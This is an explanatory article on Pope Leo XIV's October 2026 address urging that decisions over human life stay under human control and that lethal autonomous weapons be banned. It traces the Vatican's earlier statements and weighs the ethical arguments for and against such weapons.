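# Pope Leo XIV's October 2026 demand that AI never decide to take a human life

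## What did Pope Leo say on 30 October 2026?

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a small group of AI scientists and Vatican officials that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human control and that people must never delegate them to machines. He encouraged the governments about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. His predecessor, Pope Francis, had told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and Leo endorsed that rule.

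Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Armed forces also use targeting support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the order to strike to a person. Leo appealed for a ban only on autonomous weapons, but some of what he said also applies to targeting support systems.

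The Geneva meeting was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty through which states discuss autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so one state can hold up a text by objecting. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, conducts diplomacy and joins treaties as a state does. It is a party to the CCW, so Leo was commenting on talks in which his own diplomats can take part.

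Much of the speech condenses *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on AI, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and published on 25 May. The encyclical is 42,300 words long, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*. The October address takes a few minutes to read, and it cites the encyclical by paragraph number for each main point.

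### The meeting

Leo spoke in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace, his official residence, to people attending a one-day conference elsewhere in the Vatican, at the Casina Pio IV. The organisers called it "The Future of AI" and presented it as a dialogue between the Vatican and scientists on how people develop and use intelligent technologies. Daniele Piccini, who covered the audience for Vatican News, the Holy See's own news service, put the number of participants at about twenty. (His headline and opening paragraph also appear on an aggregator page, Zazoom's *mai delegare all' IA la decisione di sopprimere una vita umana* (2026), which links to the original.)

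The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, organised the day with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* lists among the participants Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chairs the Institute, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus heard the Pope's five points from a few feet away and wrote in *Report from the Vatican* (2026) that he fully endorsed them.

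Members of the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which draws on several of the Holy See's departments, or dicasteries, attended for the Vatican. Cardinal Michael Czerny heads the department that coordinates the commission in its first year, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*. At the conference he asked for a move from "words and ideas" to "concrete actions", according to a Vatican News report summarised in Zazoom's *IA dal Vaticano l'appello a regole e responsabilità umane* (2026).

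The scientists seem to have been more worried about superhuman AI than about weapons that day, and it was Leo who added the appeal about Geneva. According to statements from the Academy's press release in Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*, Russell warned that leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit a good chance that everyone will die if they succeed. Tegmark quoted AI executives who expect AI to be in charge. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's president, spoke of keeping AI at the service of the human person.

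### The five considerations

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, the official Italian text of the address, Leo XIV (2026) began by telling his visitors that they probably shared a certain unease. He said people recognise the direction AI should take but are not doing enough to move that way. He then recalled Francis's speech to the G7, called its words more timely than ever, and offered five considerations.

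He began by saying that the future of AI "is not pre-determined". People make the technology, so its future depends on their choices, and they have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" its applications. Leo thought it less important to ask what AI can do than what purpose it should serve. He said that people who see only a race to be won tend to forget those left behind, and that a reliable system that serves people is better than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences no one can adequately foresee or control. The word "reject" matters later in the speech, because banning a class of weapons means rejecting one application of AI.

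The second consideration was that "machines are tools, not persons". Leo quoted his encyclical (n. 99), which says that AI systems have no body and no experience, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He objected to proposals to give such systems rights or even legal personhood because this would blur human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". The same worry about who can be held to account comes up in arguments about autonomous weapons, where the person harmed may be dead.

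Most of the headlines drew on the next passage. Pope Leo begins it by saying that "certain decisions must never be delegated", then gives an example of the danger, states a general requirement, and draws a conclusion about weapons.

Leo's first example differs between the English and Italian texts. In the English, a person put on a "target list" or entered in a border-control database may be reduced to "a mere data point". The official Italian replaces the target list with *una lista di soggetti sospetti*, a list of suspects, which suggests police work rather than an air force choosing whom to strike. English is probably the original. The Italian news agency ANSA also seems to have reported a targeting list, judging by the version that the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna relayed in *Nikada ne prepuštajte odluke o oružju i granicama vještačkoj inteligenciji* (2026). Leo's first example was therefore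 very likely a military one, though this isn't clear from the Italian alone.

In either language, Leo's two examples, a list and a database, are records, not autonomous weapons. People may have made every entry and may make the decision that follows. Leo was troubled by what happens before that decision, when officials begin to deal with an entry instead of a human being. His concern therefore covers targeting support systems, as well as civil systems that have nothing to do with killing.

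Leo said that any decision that touches human life or liberty, or the use of force, must always stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", as quoted by Catholic Culture. A person who cannot stop the system does not provide effective oversight, and one who approves its output without knowing what it is based on is not informed. "Responsible" presumably means that someone answers for the result. Leo did not define these terms, and how much humans must be involved is the most disputed question in the debate.

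This requirement is in some tension with the statement that introduces it. If I delegate a decision to an assistant and check the work, I have still delegated it, so "never delegate" would rule out an arrangement that "always subject to oversight" might allow. The Italian doesn't settle the matter, because its phrase is *controllo umano*, and *controllo* can mean either control or checking. Leo's Italian text does use a different word, *supervisione*, a little later for the independent supervision of AI development, whereas the English uses "oversight" for both. A government that wanted a lenient reading could find one in the English, though the opening words of the passage would count against it.

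Leo concluded from this requirement that AI must be "disarmed", and he encouraged the states meeting in Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). He took the word "disarmed" from the encyclical (n. 110). According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, he had explained in May that it means freeing AI from logics of domination, exclusion and death.

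Leo worded his request mildly. He asked for "concrete steps" towards a ban, but did not set a deadline, say which weapons the ban should cover, or name a form of treaty. Silverman's article, in Newsweek, also quotes a more exact request, made in a joint statement in August by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who leads the International Committee of the Red Cross. They wanted specific prohibitions and restrictions, and asked states to use the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November to move to negotiating a legally binding instrument. It would be easier for a diplomat to check afterwards whether states had met that request than whether they had taken "concrete steps".

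Leo's fourth consideration was that intelligent technologies must serve the common good. Quoting the encyclical again (n. 161), he said that justice today also depends on access to the benefits of innovation, including medical care and knowledge. Technology that serves only a privileged few does not meet this standard, and those most in need have a special claim to the benefits.

The last challenge Leo raised, and in his view "perhaps" the most urgent, was the lack of institutions, above all effective international ones, to put ethical principles for AI into practice. He said people already know many of these principles. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that others can examine and challenge decisions about AI and people it harms have a remedy. The rule in his weapons appeal, that no machine may decide to kill, is one of the principles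 he regarded as already known, so by his account it still needs institutions to put it into practice. The talks in Geneva are one of the few places where states could turn it into an obligation with some means of enforcement.

### The text and the headlines

Piccini's headline for Vatican News read, in English, "The Pope: never delegate to AI the decision to end a human life". The headline combines two parts of the address, and no sentence in Leo's own voice corresponds to it. "Never delegate" comes from the third consideration, which is about decisions on life, freedom and force in general. The part about ending a life comes from the introduction, where Leo was reporting what Francis had said.

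Leo was paraphrasing Francis even in the clause about taking a life. The official text puts quotation marks around Francis's description of AI as a tool at once fascinating and terrible, but not around this clause, for which it gives a "cf." to the G7 speech. The Italian of the clause has *scelta* (choice), where Piccini has *decisione* (decision). Francis distinguished the two words in that speech. In the Holy See (2024) text, a machine makes technical choices, and only a human being can decide. The difference between Piccini's wording and the official Italian doesn't support much of a conclusion, because Silverman's English paraphrase of Leo also has "decision", and Piccini's quotations depart from the official Italian in other small ways, as one would expect if he was translating from English himself.

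The headline is a fair summary, since Leo adopted Francis's rule without reservation and the third consideration covers decisions to kill, along with much else. But it leaves out that Leo was also talking about borders and liberty, and that he asked states to act. In the opening paragraph, the reporter, Piccini, describes the Church's teaching on the principle as "immovable", but Leo's own phrase was "more timely than ever".

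The wording became firmer as it spread. By the next morning, the local Aosta Valley news site Valledaostaglocal.it had presented a version of it as a direct quotation from the Pope in its headline, *Mai delegare all'intelligenza artificiale la decisione di togliere una vita umana* (2026). The site's summary was more accurate, since it mentioned liberty, the use of force and the appeal for a ban. Another Italian outlet, The Social Post, referred in its headline to the power to kill and added that the real danger is still man. Zazoom's *Mai affidare all'intelligenza artificiale il potere di uccidere* (2026) preserves that headline.

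The verb "delegate" in the first of these headlines had a precedent. At a general audience on 16 September, Leo had warned against delegating to algorithms decisions that belong to human conscience, according to a report by the agency LaPresse that Zazoom's *AI Papa Leone XIV avverte* (2026) reproduces. "Never delegate" was by then a recognisable theme of his, which may be why it seemed natural to attach it to Francis's sentence.

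Other newsrooms emphasized different parts of the speech. ANSA, as relayed by Federalna, focused on weapons and borders, closely following the third consideration. InfoVaticana, a Spanish-language Catholic site, led *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) with the statement that machines are tools, not persons. In *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*, on the technology news site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) combined that statement and the call to disarm in one headline and described the Pope as urging a ban before the Geneva talks.

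The two American reports differ the most from each other. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) led with the missing institutions, mentioned life-or-death decisions in only a single clause near the end, and did not mention weapons or Geneva. Silverman's Newsweek report focused on weapons, opening with the call to disarm AI and the coming talks. It set the Pope's words alongside signs of alarm inside the AI industry, such as Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September.

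AP's choice seems closer to Leo's own emphasis, because he called the institutional gap the most urgent challenge. But AP did not mention that he had also addressed the governments about to discuss autonomous weapons. Newsweek did, in slightly stronger terms than his. It used "urging" where Leo said "encourage", and it placed "must be disarmed" beside the weapons talks, which makes "disarmed" sound as if it were only about weapons. Leo uses the word for AI's place in society as a whole.

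### What authority the address has

Popes often speak to visiting groups, and an address of this kind ranks low among forms of papal teaching. An encyclical ranks well above it, because a pope issues one expressly to teach the whole Church. Neither is normally an infallible definition, which popes have very rarely made. For teaching short of that, the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church, *Lumen Gentium* (1964), still asks Catholics for a religious assent of mind and will. It lists three signs of how strongly a pope means to commit himself to a teaching, which are the character of the document, how often he repeats the doctrine, and his manner of speaking.

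The October address, given to twenty visitors, would carry little weight on its own. Its force comes mostly from repeating earlier teaching. Francis stated the rule about killing in 2024, Leo devoted a passage of the encyclical to the subject (nn. 198–200), and in October he cited both. A Catholic who dismissed the address as a passing remark would still have to account for the encyclical.

Leo used "never" and "always" when he spoke about delegation and human control, but "encourage" when he spoke about the ban. Catholic moral theology treats the first as a moral principle and the second as a judgement about how to apply it. That judgement depends on facts such as whether a ban would work and who would obey it, and Catholics may disagree with a pope on such questions in good conscience. So a Catholic officer could accept that no machine should decide to kill and still doubt that a treaty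 negotiated by consensus in Geneva is the way to prevent it. Rejecting the principle would be much harder to reconcile with Catholic teaching.

For some Catholics the conflict is personal. Albert (2026) began *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, published six weeks after the encyclical, by asking what to do when two identities stand "on opposite sides of a moral and spiritual battlefield". Governments are under no such pressure, since Leo's statements do not legally bind states and the Holy See is one of more than a hundred parties to the CCW.

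## Where did the rule and the word "disarm" come from?

The rule predates Leo's papacy. Vatican diplomats had argued for most of it in Geneva since 2014, and in 2024 Francis stated it to the G7 leaders in the thirteen-word sentence that Leo later endorsed. Leo took the word "disarm" from his own way of talking about peace. In the encyclical he gave it a meaning that goes well beyond weapons, and in October he again used it in connection with weapons.

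### Ten years of statements in Geneva

The parties to the CCW held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative to the UN in Geneva, spoke on the opening day. According to the text in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), he called "meaningful human involvement" absolutely essential in decisions about life and death, and argued that autonomous weapons can never replace the human capacity for moral reasoning, even in war. Vatican Radio's *Vatican official voices opposition to automated weapons systems* (2014) adds that he thought no amount of sophistication or programming would change this.

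His phrase was close to "meaningful human control" over attacks, which the British disarmament group Article 36 had begun campaigning for the year before. Diplomats have argued about that wording ever since.

Tomasi asked for less than his argument implied. At the next expert meeting, in April 2015, he said it would be wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that humans cannot effectively control (Vatican Radio, 2015). Taken literally, that prohibition would not cover autonomous weapons that humans *can* effectively control. His argument from the year before, about moral reasoning, would rule those out too, because a weapon that a commander can switch off still doesn't reason morally. The Vatican has combined an absolute principle with a more flexible request many times since, and Leo did it again in October.

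By November 2018 the request was firmer. Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, told the CCW parties that states must ban fully autonomous lethal weapons before they become a reality in future wars, according to Catholic Focus' *Fully automated and autonomous lethal weapons systems must be banned now*. One reason he gave was that war would become more detached from human agency, which would put in question "the humanity of our societies", meaning the societies that deploy the weapons as well as those attacked with them.

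The Holy See tried to turn these objections into rules in *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, its working paper for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The phrase "normative and operational framework" came from the mandate that states had given the CCW's expert group in 2019, so the Vatican was now offering its ethics in a form that negotiators could use. The conference ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty.

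### Francis at the G7

On 14 June 2024, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy, Francis became the first pope to attend a G7 summit. He read only part of his speech aloud, according to *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), a report carried by the US bishops' conference (USCCB). The Holy See Press Office published the full text as *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). The rule about killing comes about a third of the way through, as the conclusion of an argument about tools.

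Francis considered AI a tool, but one that differs from a knife, which the person holding it controls. An AI system can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make choices independently of its user. He said that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either defined criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but they can decide as well, and a decision requires the practical evaluation that Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. He therefore argued that decisions must stay with people even when events are dramatic and urgent. He said that people who had to depend on the choices of machines would have no hope, and that human dignity depends on keeping a space for "proper human control" over what AI programs choose.

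He turned to war only after this. He called it urgent to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", starting with a commitment to ever greater human control. He added, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

Francis wrote "choose" rather than "decide", and by his definitions a machine can only do the first. A rule against machines *deciding* to kill would therefore forbid something impossible. A machine chooses, in his sense, whenever it picks one option out of several, so a weapon that sorts the shapes in front of its camera and fires at one of them has made a technical choice. His sentence, read with the paragraph before it, forbids that choice when a human life depends on it, whether or not anyone thinks the machine capable of judgement.

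The control Francis asked for in the meantime is vaguer, and the English translations differ. The Vatican's version has "ever greater and proper human control", where "proper" could mean almost anything. ANSA's *Pope says no machine can take human life* (2024) translated the same words as "more and more meaningful human control", which is much closer to the phrase diplomats use. A delegate in Geneva would recognise ANSA's version as a negotiating position.

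Francis also applied the argument outside war. His longest example was a judge who uses software to help decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program predicts the risk of reoffending from the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessment, and may also draw on ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years earlier could affect the result. Francis thought this sometimes risks "de facto delegating to a machine the last word", and he objected partly because people change and can surprise us, which a machine can't take into account. The judge in this example still signs the order, so Francis was already worried about people who formally make a decision but in practice leave it to a machine. The same worry lies behind Leo's remark in October about people reduced to entries on a list.

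In his peace message for January 2024, Francis had called for an international treaty on the development and use of AI in general, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted that he did not explicitly repeat that call at the G7 summit. He did ask the G7 leaders to ban one kind of military AI. They instead acknowledged "the need for a framework for responsible development and use" of military AI and encouraged states to comply with international law, according to PBS's *Pope Francis will be first pontiff to address G7 summit*.

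Tomasi and Jurkovič had already said most of this about weapons. Francis added a line short enough to remember, the authority of a pope speaking in person to heads of government, and an argument that needs no premises about the law of war because it starts from what it means to decide.

### From a speech to an encyclical

The Holy See's diplomats used Francis's G7 speech within weeks. On 26 August 2024 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, its current representative in Geneva, told the CCW's expert group that it was of the utmost urgency to deliver "a solid legally binding instrument". In the meantime he wanted an immediate moratorium on the development and use of autonomous weapons, Catholic News Agency (2024) reported. He also deplored the testing of new and more sophisticated weapons on real battlefields. The text in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for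 a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) has five footnotes, of which three refer to the G7 speech and one to the working paper of 2021.

In 2014 Tomasi had set human involvement as a condition without saying what legal form it should take. Ten years later Balestrero specified the form and proposed a moratorium while states negotiated it. He also went further than Francis, who had wanted states to ban the use of these weapons but only reconsider their development, which Balestrero's moratorium would halt.

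The rule entered a doctrinal text in January 2025, when two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence that Francis had approved. *Antiqua et Nova* quotes his G7 sentence word for word (n. 100) and adds arguments about consequences. It argues that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which works against the principle that war must be a last resort, and that they could set off a destabilising arms race. It also takes up the fear of some AI researchers that such technology might threaten whole regions or even humanity's survival (n. 101). Evidence that a particular weapon shortens wars or stays within its limits could in principle answer these arguments, but it would not answer Francis's claim that only a person can decide.

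Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo on 8 May. Leo's diplomats kept the existing position. In September 2025 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who handles the Holy See's relations with other states, raised its concerns about autonomous weapons at a UN Security Council debate on AI.

In his World Day of Peace message that December, Leo warned that political and military leaders increasingly "shirk responsibility" as decisions about life and death are "delegated" to machines, according to Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV warns against destructive spiral of autonomous weapons and escalation*. He called this an "unprecedented destructive betrayal" of the principles of humanism on which civilisation rests. His concern was that leaders could blame the machines, whereas Francis and Tomasi had mostly talked about what machines lack. He also pointed to the "enormous concentrations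 of private economic and financial interests" pushing states in this direction, and economic power would become a large part of what he meant by disarming AI.

In a speech two months later, in February 2026, Monsignor Daniel Pacho, a senior official in the Secretariat of State, discussed both disarmament and AI. He was addressing the Conference on Disarmament, a standing UN forum in Geneva that is separate from the CCW. Watkins (2026), in *Holy See*, summed up his message as a plea not to weaponise outer space or AI. Pacho called disarmament a "moral imperative" but not an end in itself, since its purpose is to build trust and a just and lasting peace.

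Leo then wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas* that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and that it must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in English in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, presented this as a continuation of the Church's long-held position. That is right about the principle, but the word "opaque" extends the rule from autonomous weapons to at least some targeting support systems. Unlike an automated process, which runs without a person, an opaque one may end with a person, such as an officer who receives a recommended target and cannot find out why the software recommended it.

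The encyclical supports the stricter reading of "oversight" in the English text of the October address over the lenient one the word also allows. The English text of the encyclical has "control" instead, in a sentence otherwise so similar that Leo was plainly restating it, and he cited the encyclical's section on the subject (nn. 198–200) at that point in the address. He did widen the rule in October, extending the encyclical's requirement for lethal force to decisions about human freedom.

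The encyclical gave the rule a higher rank than ever before, a fuller justification (nn. 197–199) and a slogan. It also contains a disputed remark that just war theory is outdated (n. 192).

### What Leo means by "disarm"

In his first public greeting as pope, from the balcony of St Peter's on the evening of his election, Leo XIV described the peace of the risen Christ as "unarmed and disarming". The Italian word for "unarmed" here is *disarmata*, which can mean either having no weapons or having had them taken away. Leo uses the same word in the official Italian text of the October address, where he says that AI must be *disarmata*. English readers see "unarmed" in one place and "disarmed" in the other, and can easily miss the repetition.

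He used the phrase again in the title of his December 2025 peace message, where he also warned about leaders delegating life and death to machines. The two ideas were therefore in one document five months before he joined them in the encyclical. But a disarming peace leads other people to lower their guard, whereas in the encyclical AI is what someone has to disarm.

Leo explains in n. 110 that disarming AI means freeing it from a rivalry that is military but also economic and cognitive. The economic rivalry is visible in the race between companies, and between the states that back them, for the most powerful systems. The meaning of "cognitive" is less clear. It presumably covers competition over what people know, believe and pay attention to, which fits Leo's remark when he presented the encyclical that peace itself is at risk "when technology weakens our critical sense".

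In the same paragraph, Leo explains that disarming AI means stopping it from dominating people, which for him includes ending monopoly control of it. It does not mean rejecting technology. His use of the word therefore covers more than an arms treaty would. By his definition, a company's monopoly over AI would require disarming even if the company never sold anything to an army.

Leo chose to sign the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical in which Leo XIII, whose name he took, responded to the condition of factory workers. *Rerum Novarum* was about who holds economic power and what they owe to those who don't, and an economic sense of "disarm" fits that tradition.

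He gave his fullest account of the word on 25 May, in an address that the Holy See Press Office published in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He said he had deliberately chosen a strong word because the moment needed words that attract attention and awaken consciences. He also described three concerns that had led him to it, of which only the first is military. He had heard "very troubling voices" about weapons becoming so autonomous that people can hardly govern them. He had heard about software that can keep people from getting medical care, work or security because the data behind it are biased. And he had noticed the silence of people who have no voice when others make the decisions.

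Leo then compared AI with nuclear technology. The Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament, he said, because every great technical power can affect people's lives and so needs moral discernment and public control. (The Holy See was among the first to ratify the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in 2017.) He said AI must be disarmed "in a similar sense" and, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone.

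The comparison helps answer the charge that he is against technology, since people can want to abolish nuclear warheads without wanting to close nuclear power stations. It is less helpful as a guide to action. Inspectors can count warheads and watch engineers take them apart, but a general-purpose AI model has no separate military part to remove, because the same software may summarise medical records and rank targets. Nobody can dismantle an economic or cognitive rivalry under inspection either. "Disarm" in Leo's wide sense describes a direction more than a goal that could be reached and verified, and critics could fairly ask how anyone would know it had happened.

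Leo may not have meant "disarm" so strongly. In the same address he immediately added that disarming is not enough and that "we must build". He recalled the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he was a missionary, and the biblical figure Nehemiah, who gathered discouraged people to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem. He told his audience not to fear AI, and he thanked Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, for accepting an invitation to take part. Leo is unlikely to have launched his encyclical alongside Olah if he wanted people to give up the technology. Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, written by a Catholic professor who teaches AI, makes the same case using the Church's record. The Vatican led the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Salesforce have signed, and priests who are also scientists and engineers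 advise governments and technology companies on AI.

### The narrower use in October

Very little of this appears in the October address. Leo goes straight from requiring human oversight to the word "disarmed", and in the same sentence to a ban on autonomous weapons. He doesn't mention economic or cognitive rivalry, or monopolies, in that passage. He talks about the race to build AI and about technology that serves a privileged few in other parts of the speech, but doesn't use the word "disarmed" there.

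Even so, "disarm" in the October speech covers more than military uses of AI. Leo's reason for disarming AI includes decisions about freedom, and one of his two examples was a border-control database. A close listener would conclude that disarming AI has something to do with police and immigration officers as well as armies. In the published text, Leo also put the word in quotation marks and cited n. 110, so readers can tell that he is using it in a special sense. People who only heard the speech or read a wire report of it get neither signal.

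Most journalists followed the order of his sentence. The Spanish agency EFE, in ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026), reported that Leo wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons *since* AI "has to be disarmed". Leo had joined the two with "and". EFE's "since" makes the need to disarm AI the reason for the ban, which is a reasonable inference, but it makes it easier to suppose that disarming AI involves only the ban. EFE also called the November meeting "the conference on disarmament", which makes the word look purely military. The Rome edition of Corriere della Sera, in a summary preserved in Zazoom's *Papa Leone* (2026), put both calls in its opening sentence, though its headline paired "disarmed" with a reminder that these systems have no conscience. Silverman, in Newsweek, linked the word to the Geneva talks in the headline.

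The headline of *Papa Leone XIV*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, says AI must be disarmed but does not mention weapons. *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, from the Austrian Catholic agency Kathpress, leaves "disarm" out of its headline. It opens with international rules and lists the ban on autonomous weapons after oversight and clear responsibilities.

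Reporters who took "disarmed" to be about weapons in October were mostly fair to the speech, since Leo used the word between mentions of the use of force and a weapons ban. But their reading was less faithful to the idea behind the word, which he had explained publicly five months earlier.

That excuse doesn't apply to the coverage in May, because Leo defined "disarm" on the day he published the encyclical. News Times' *Pope demands AI weapons be disarmed* (2026), from a Nigerian news site, reported a demand to disarm AI weapons, which is different from and much smaller than Leo's statement that AI needs to be disarmed. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, from the American bishops' news service, was better. It quoted his explanation and connected the word with his older warnings that AI can weaken human discernment, distort reality and replace relationships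 with simulations.

A reader may also choose the military sense deliberately. In ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a humanitarian worker with years of experience in conflict-affected communities in Nigeria argues that the phrase "deserves to be taken at its most literal". This is advocacy, but there is a practical case for it, because a ban on autonomous weapons is the only part of Leo's programme that already has a treaty body and a scheduled date. However, Leo's definition in n. 110 also places demands on companies whose AI is never used in war, and the literal reading leaves them out.

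## Why should a machine never decide to kill?

Leo gives his reasons in three paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas* (nn. 197–199). The central passage is in n. 198, which USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) reproduces in English. Leo writes that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. He concludes that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

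The three paragraphs contain at least four arguments, which need different premises:

- Deciding to kill someone is a moral judgement, and a moral judgement takes a conscience and the ability to recognise the other as a person. Machines have neither, so the decision can't be theirs.
- Someone must answer for every killing. A machine can't answer for anything, and people who let it choose can more easily avoid answering themselves.
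- Nobody can undo a death, so whoever decides needs time to doubt and to stop. Armies want machines partly because they act before anyone could do either.
- People hold back from violence when they see the face of the person they would hurt. Weapons that spare them the sight make violence easier to begin.

As in *Antiqua et Nova*, only some of Leo's case depends on consequences. Evidence could refute his argument about faces, which is a prediction, but not his argument from conscience. He moves between the two kinds of argument without saying so.

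Some of the background is religious. The American bishops support the rule with Psalm 115, in which God gives the earth to "the children of Adam", and with a human dignity that God himself "knit" together. Catholics also mean more by conscience than skill in moral reasoning. The Second Vatican Council described it as the place where a person is alone with God, and in this sense no engineer could build a conscience.

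Owuamanam (2026), the Nigerian humanitarian worker who wants states to take "disarm" literally, is also a Jesuit in training. He argues that no one may give an algorithm the authority to end a human life, because no one rightfully has that authority. Taken strictly, this would also forbid soldiers to kill, so it supports pacifism better than it supports a rule about machines.

A secular reader can accept most of the rest. A person can think that someone should answer for a death, or that haste is dangerous when mistakes are permanent, without believing in God. Such a reader can replace "conscience" with the ability to see a reason not to kill and be moved by it. Philosophers have debated autonomous weapons on secular premises since the 2000s, and several reached positions close to Leo's long before he did.

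### Would machines kill fewer innocent people?

If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, more innocent people would die under Leo's rule. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army partly funded, thinks that machines could eventually do better than soldiers. He argues that soldiers commit atrocities out of revenge, frustration, inexperience or pleasure in power, and that a robot need not have any of these failings. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself, so when it is unsure whom it is looking at, it can hold its fire and risk being destroyed.

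Arkin adds that robots could have better sensors than human eyes, combine information from more sources, and report crimes by the soldiers alongside them. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If robots came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, he thinks there might be a moral duty to use them. He notes that Human Rights Watch, which wants them banned, once made a similar argument for using precision-guided bombs in cities.

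Arkin was careful about how much he claimed. He had tested his prototype only in simulation, and he expected success only in narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states. He also supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

That call for a moratorium came from Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In his 2013 report, Heyns doubted that robots could recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering, or tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. He also accepted that humans are not always better at this. A machine that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might already meet the legal standard. Machine perception has improved enormously since 2013, so a permanent ban on machines deciding to kill can't depend on their being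 bad at these distinctions.

Saving more lives isn't always enough to justify a policy, because it also matters who bears the risk. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) show this with a case from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which lowers the expected deaths to 20. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which lowers the expected deaths to 11. Simpson and Müller reject the second policy, even though it saves more lives, because it puts a million people in greater danger for the sake of the others.

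Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions for using what they call killer robots. The robots must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. If both hold, the civilians are better off than before, even though the soldiers who stay at home gain more. Simpson and Müller favour regulation over a ban, and think some weapons could meet these conditions fairly soon, for example underwater, in air-to-air combat, or against armoured vehicles with a distinctive shape and heat signature.

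### When a better weapon does more harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that human crews carry out 200 strikes in a war and wrongly kill one person in 5% of them, or 10 people in total. A machine carrying out the same strikes would wrongly kill one person in 2% of them, or 4 people. A government that follows Leo's rule and keeps its crews therefore seems to wrongly kill 6 more people than it would by using the machine.

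Now suppose the machine is cheap and puts none of its owner's soldiers in danger, so the government uses it more often. At 500 strikes, a 2% error rate means 10 wrongful deaths, as many as the crews would have caused. At 600 strikes it means 12, so the more accurate weapon has killed more innocent people. The break-even point is the ratio of the error rates, here 5 ÷ 2, so the machine does more harm once it carries out more than two and a half times as many strikes as the crews.

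These totals leave out everyone the strikes kill lawfully. If each strike kills one person, the crews kill 190 enemy fighters and the machine, at 500 strikes, kills 490. Leo also regards enemy soldiers as persons, so for him the machine would be worse well before it reached 500 strikes.

Fear of dying, losing loved ones and having to kill restrains people from going to war. Heyns argued that all three fears weaken on the side that has robots. He wrote that total casualties could rise even if each conflict caused fewer. He also objected to comparing robots with ground troops, because if the public wouldn't support an invasion, the alternative to sending robots may be using no force at all.

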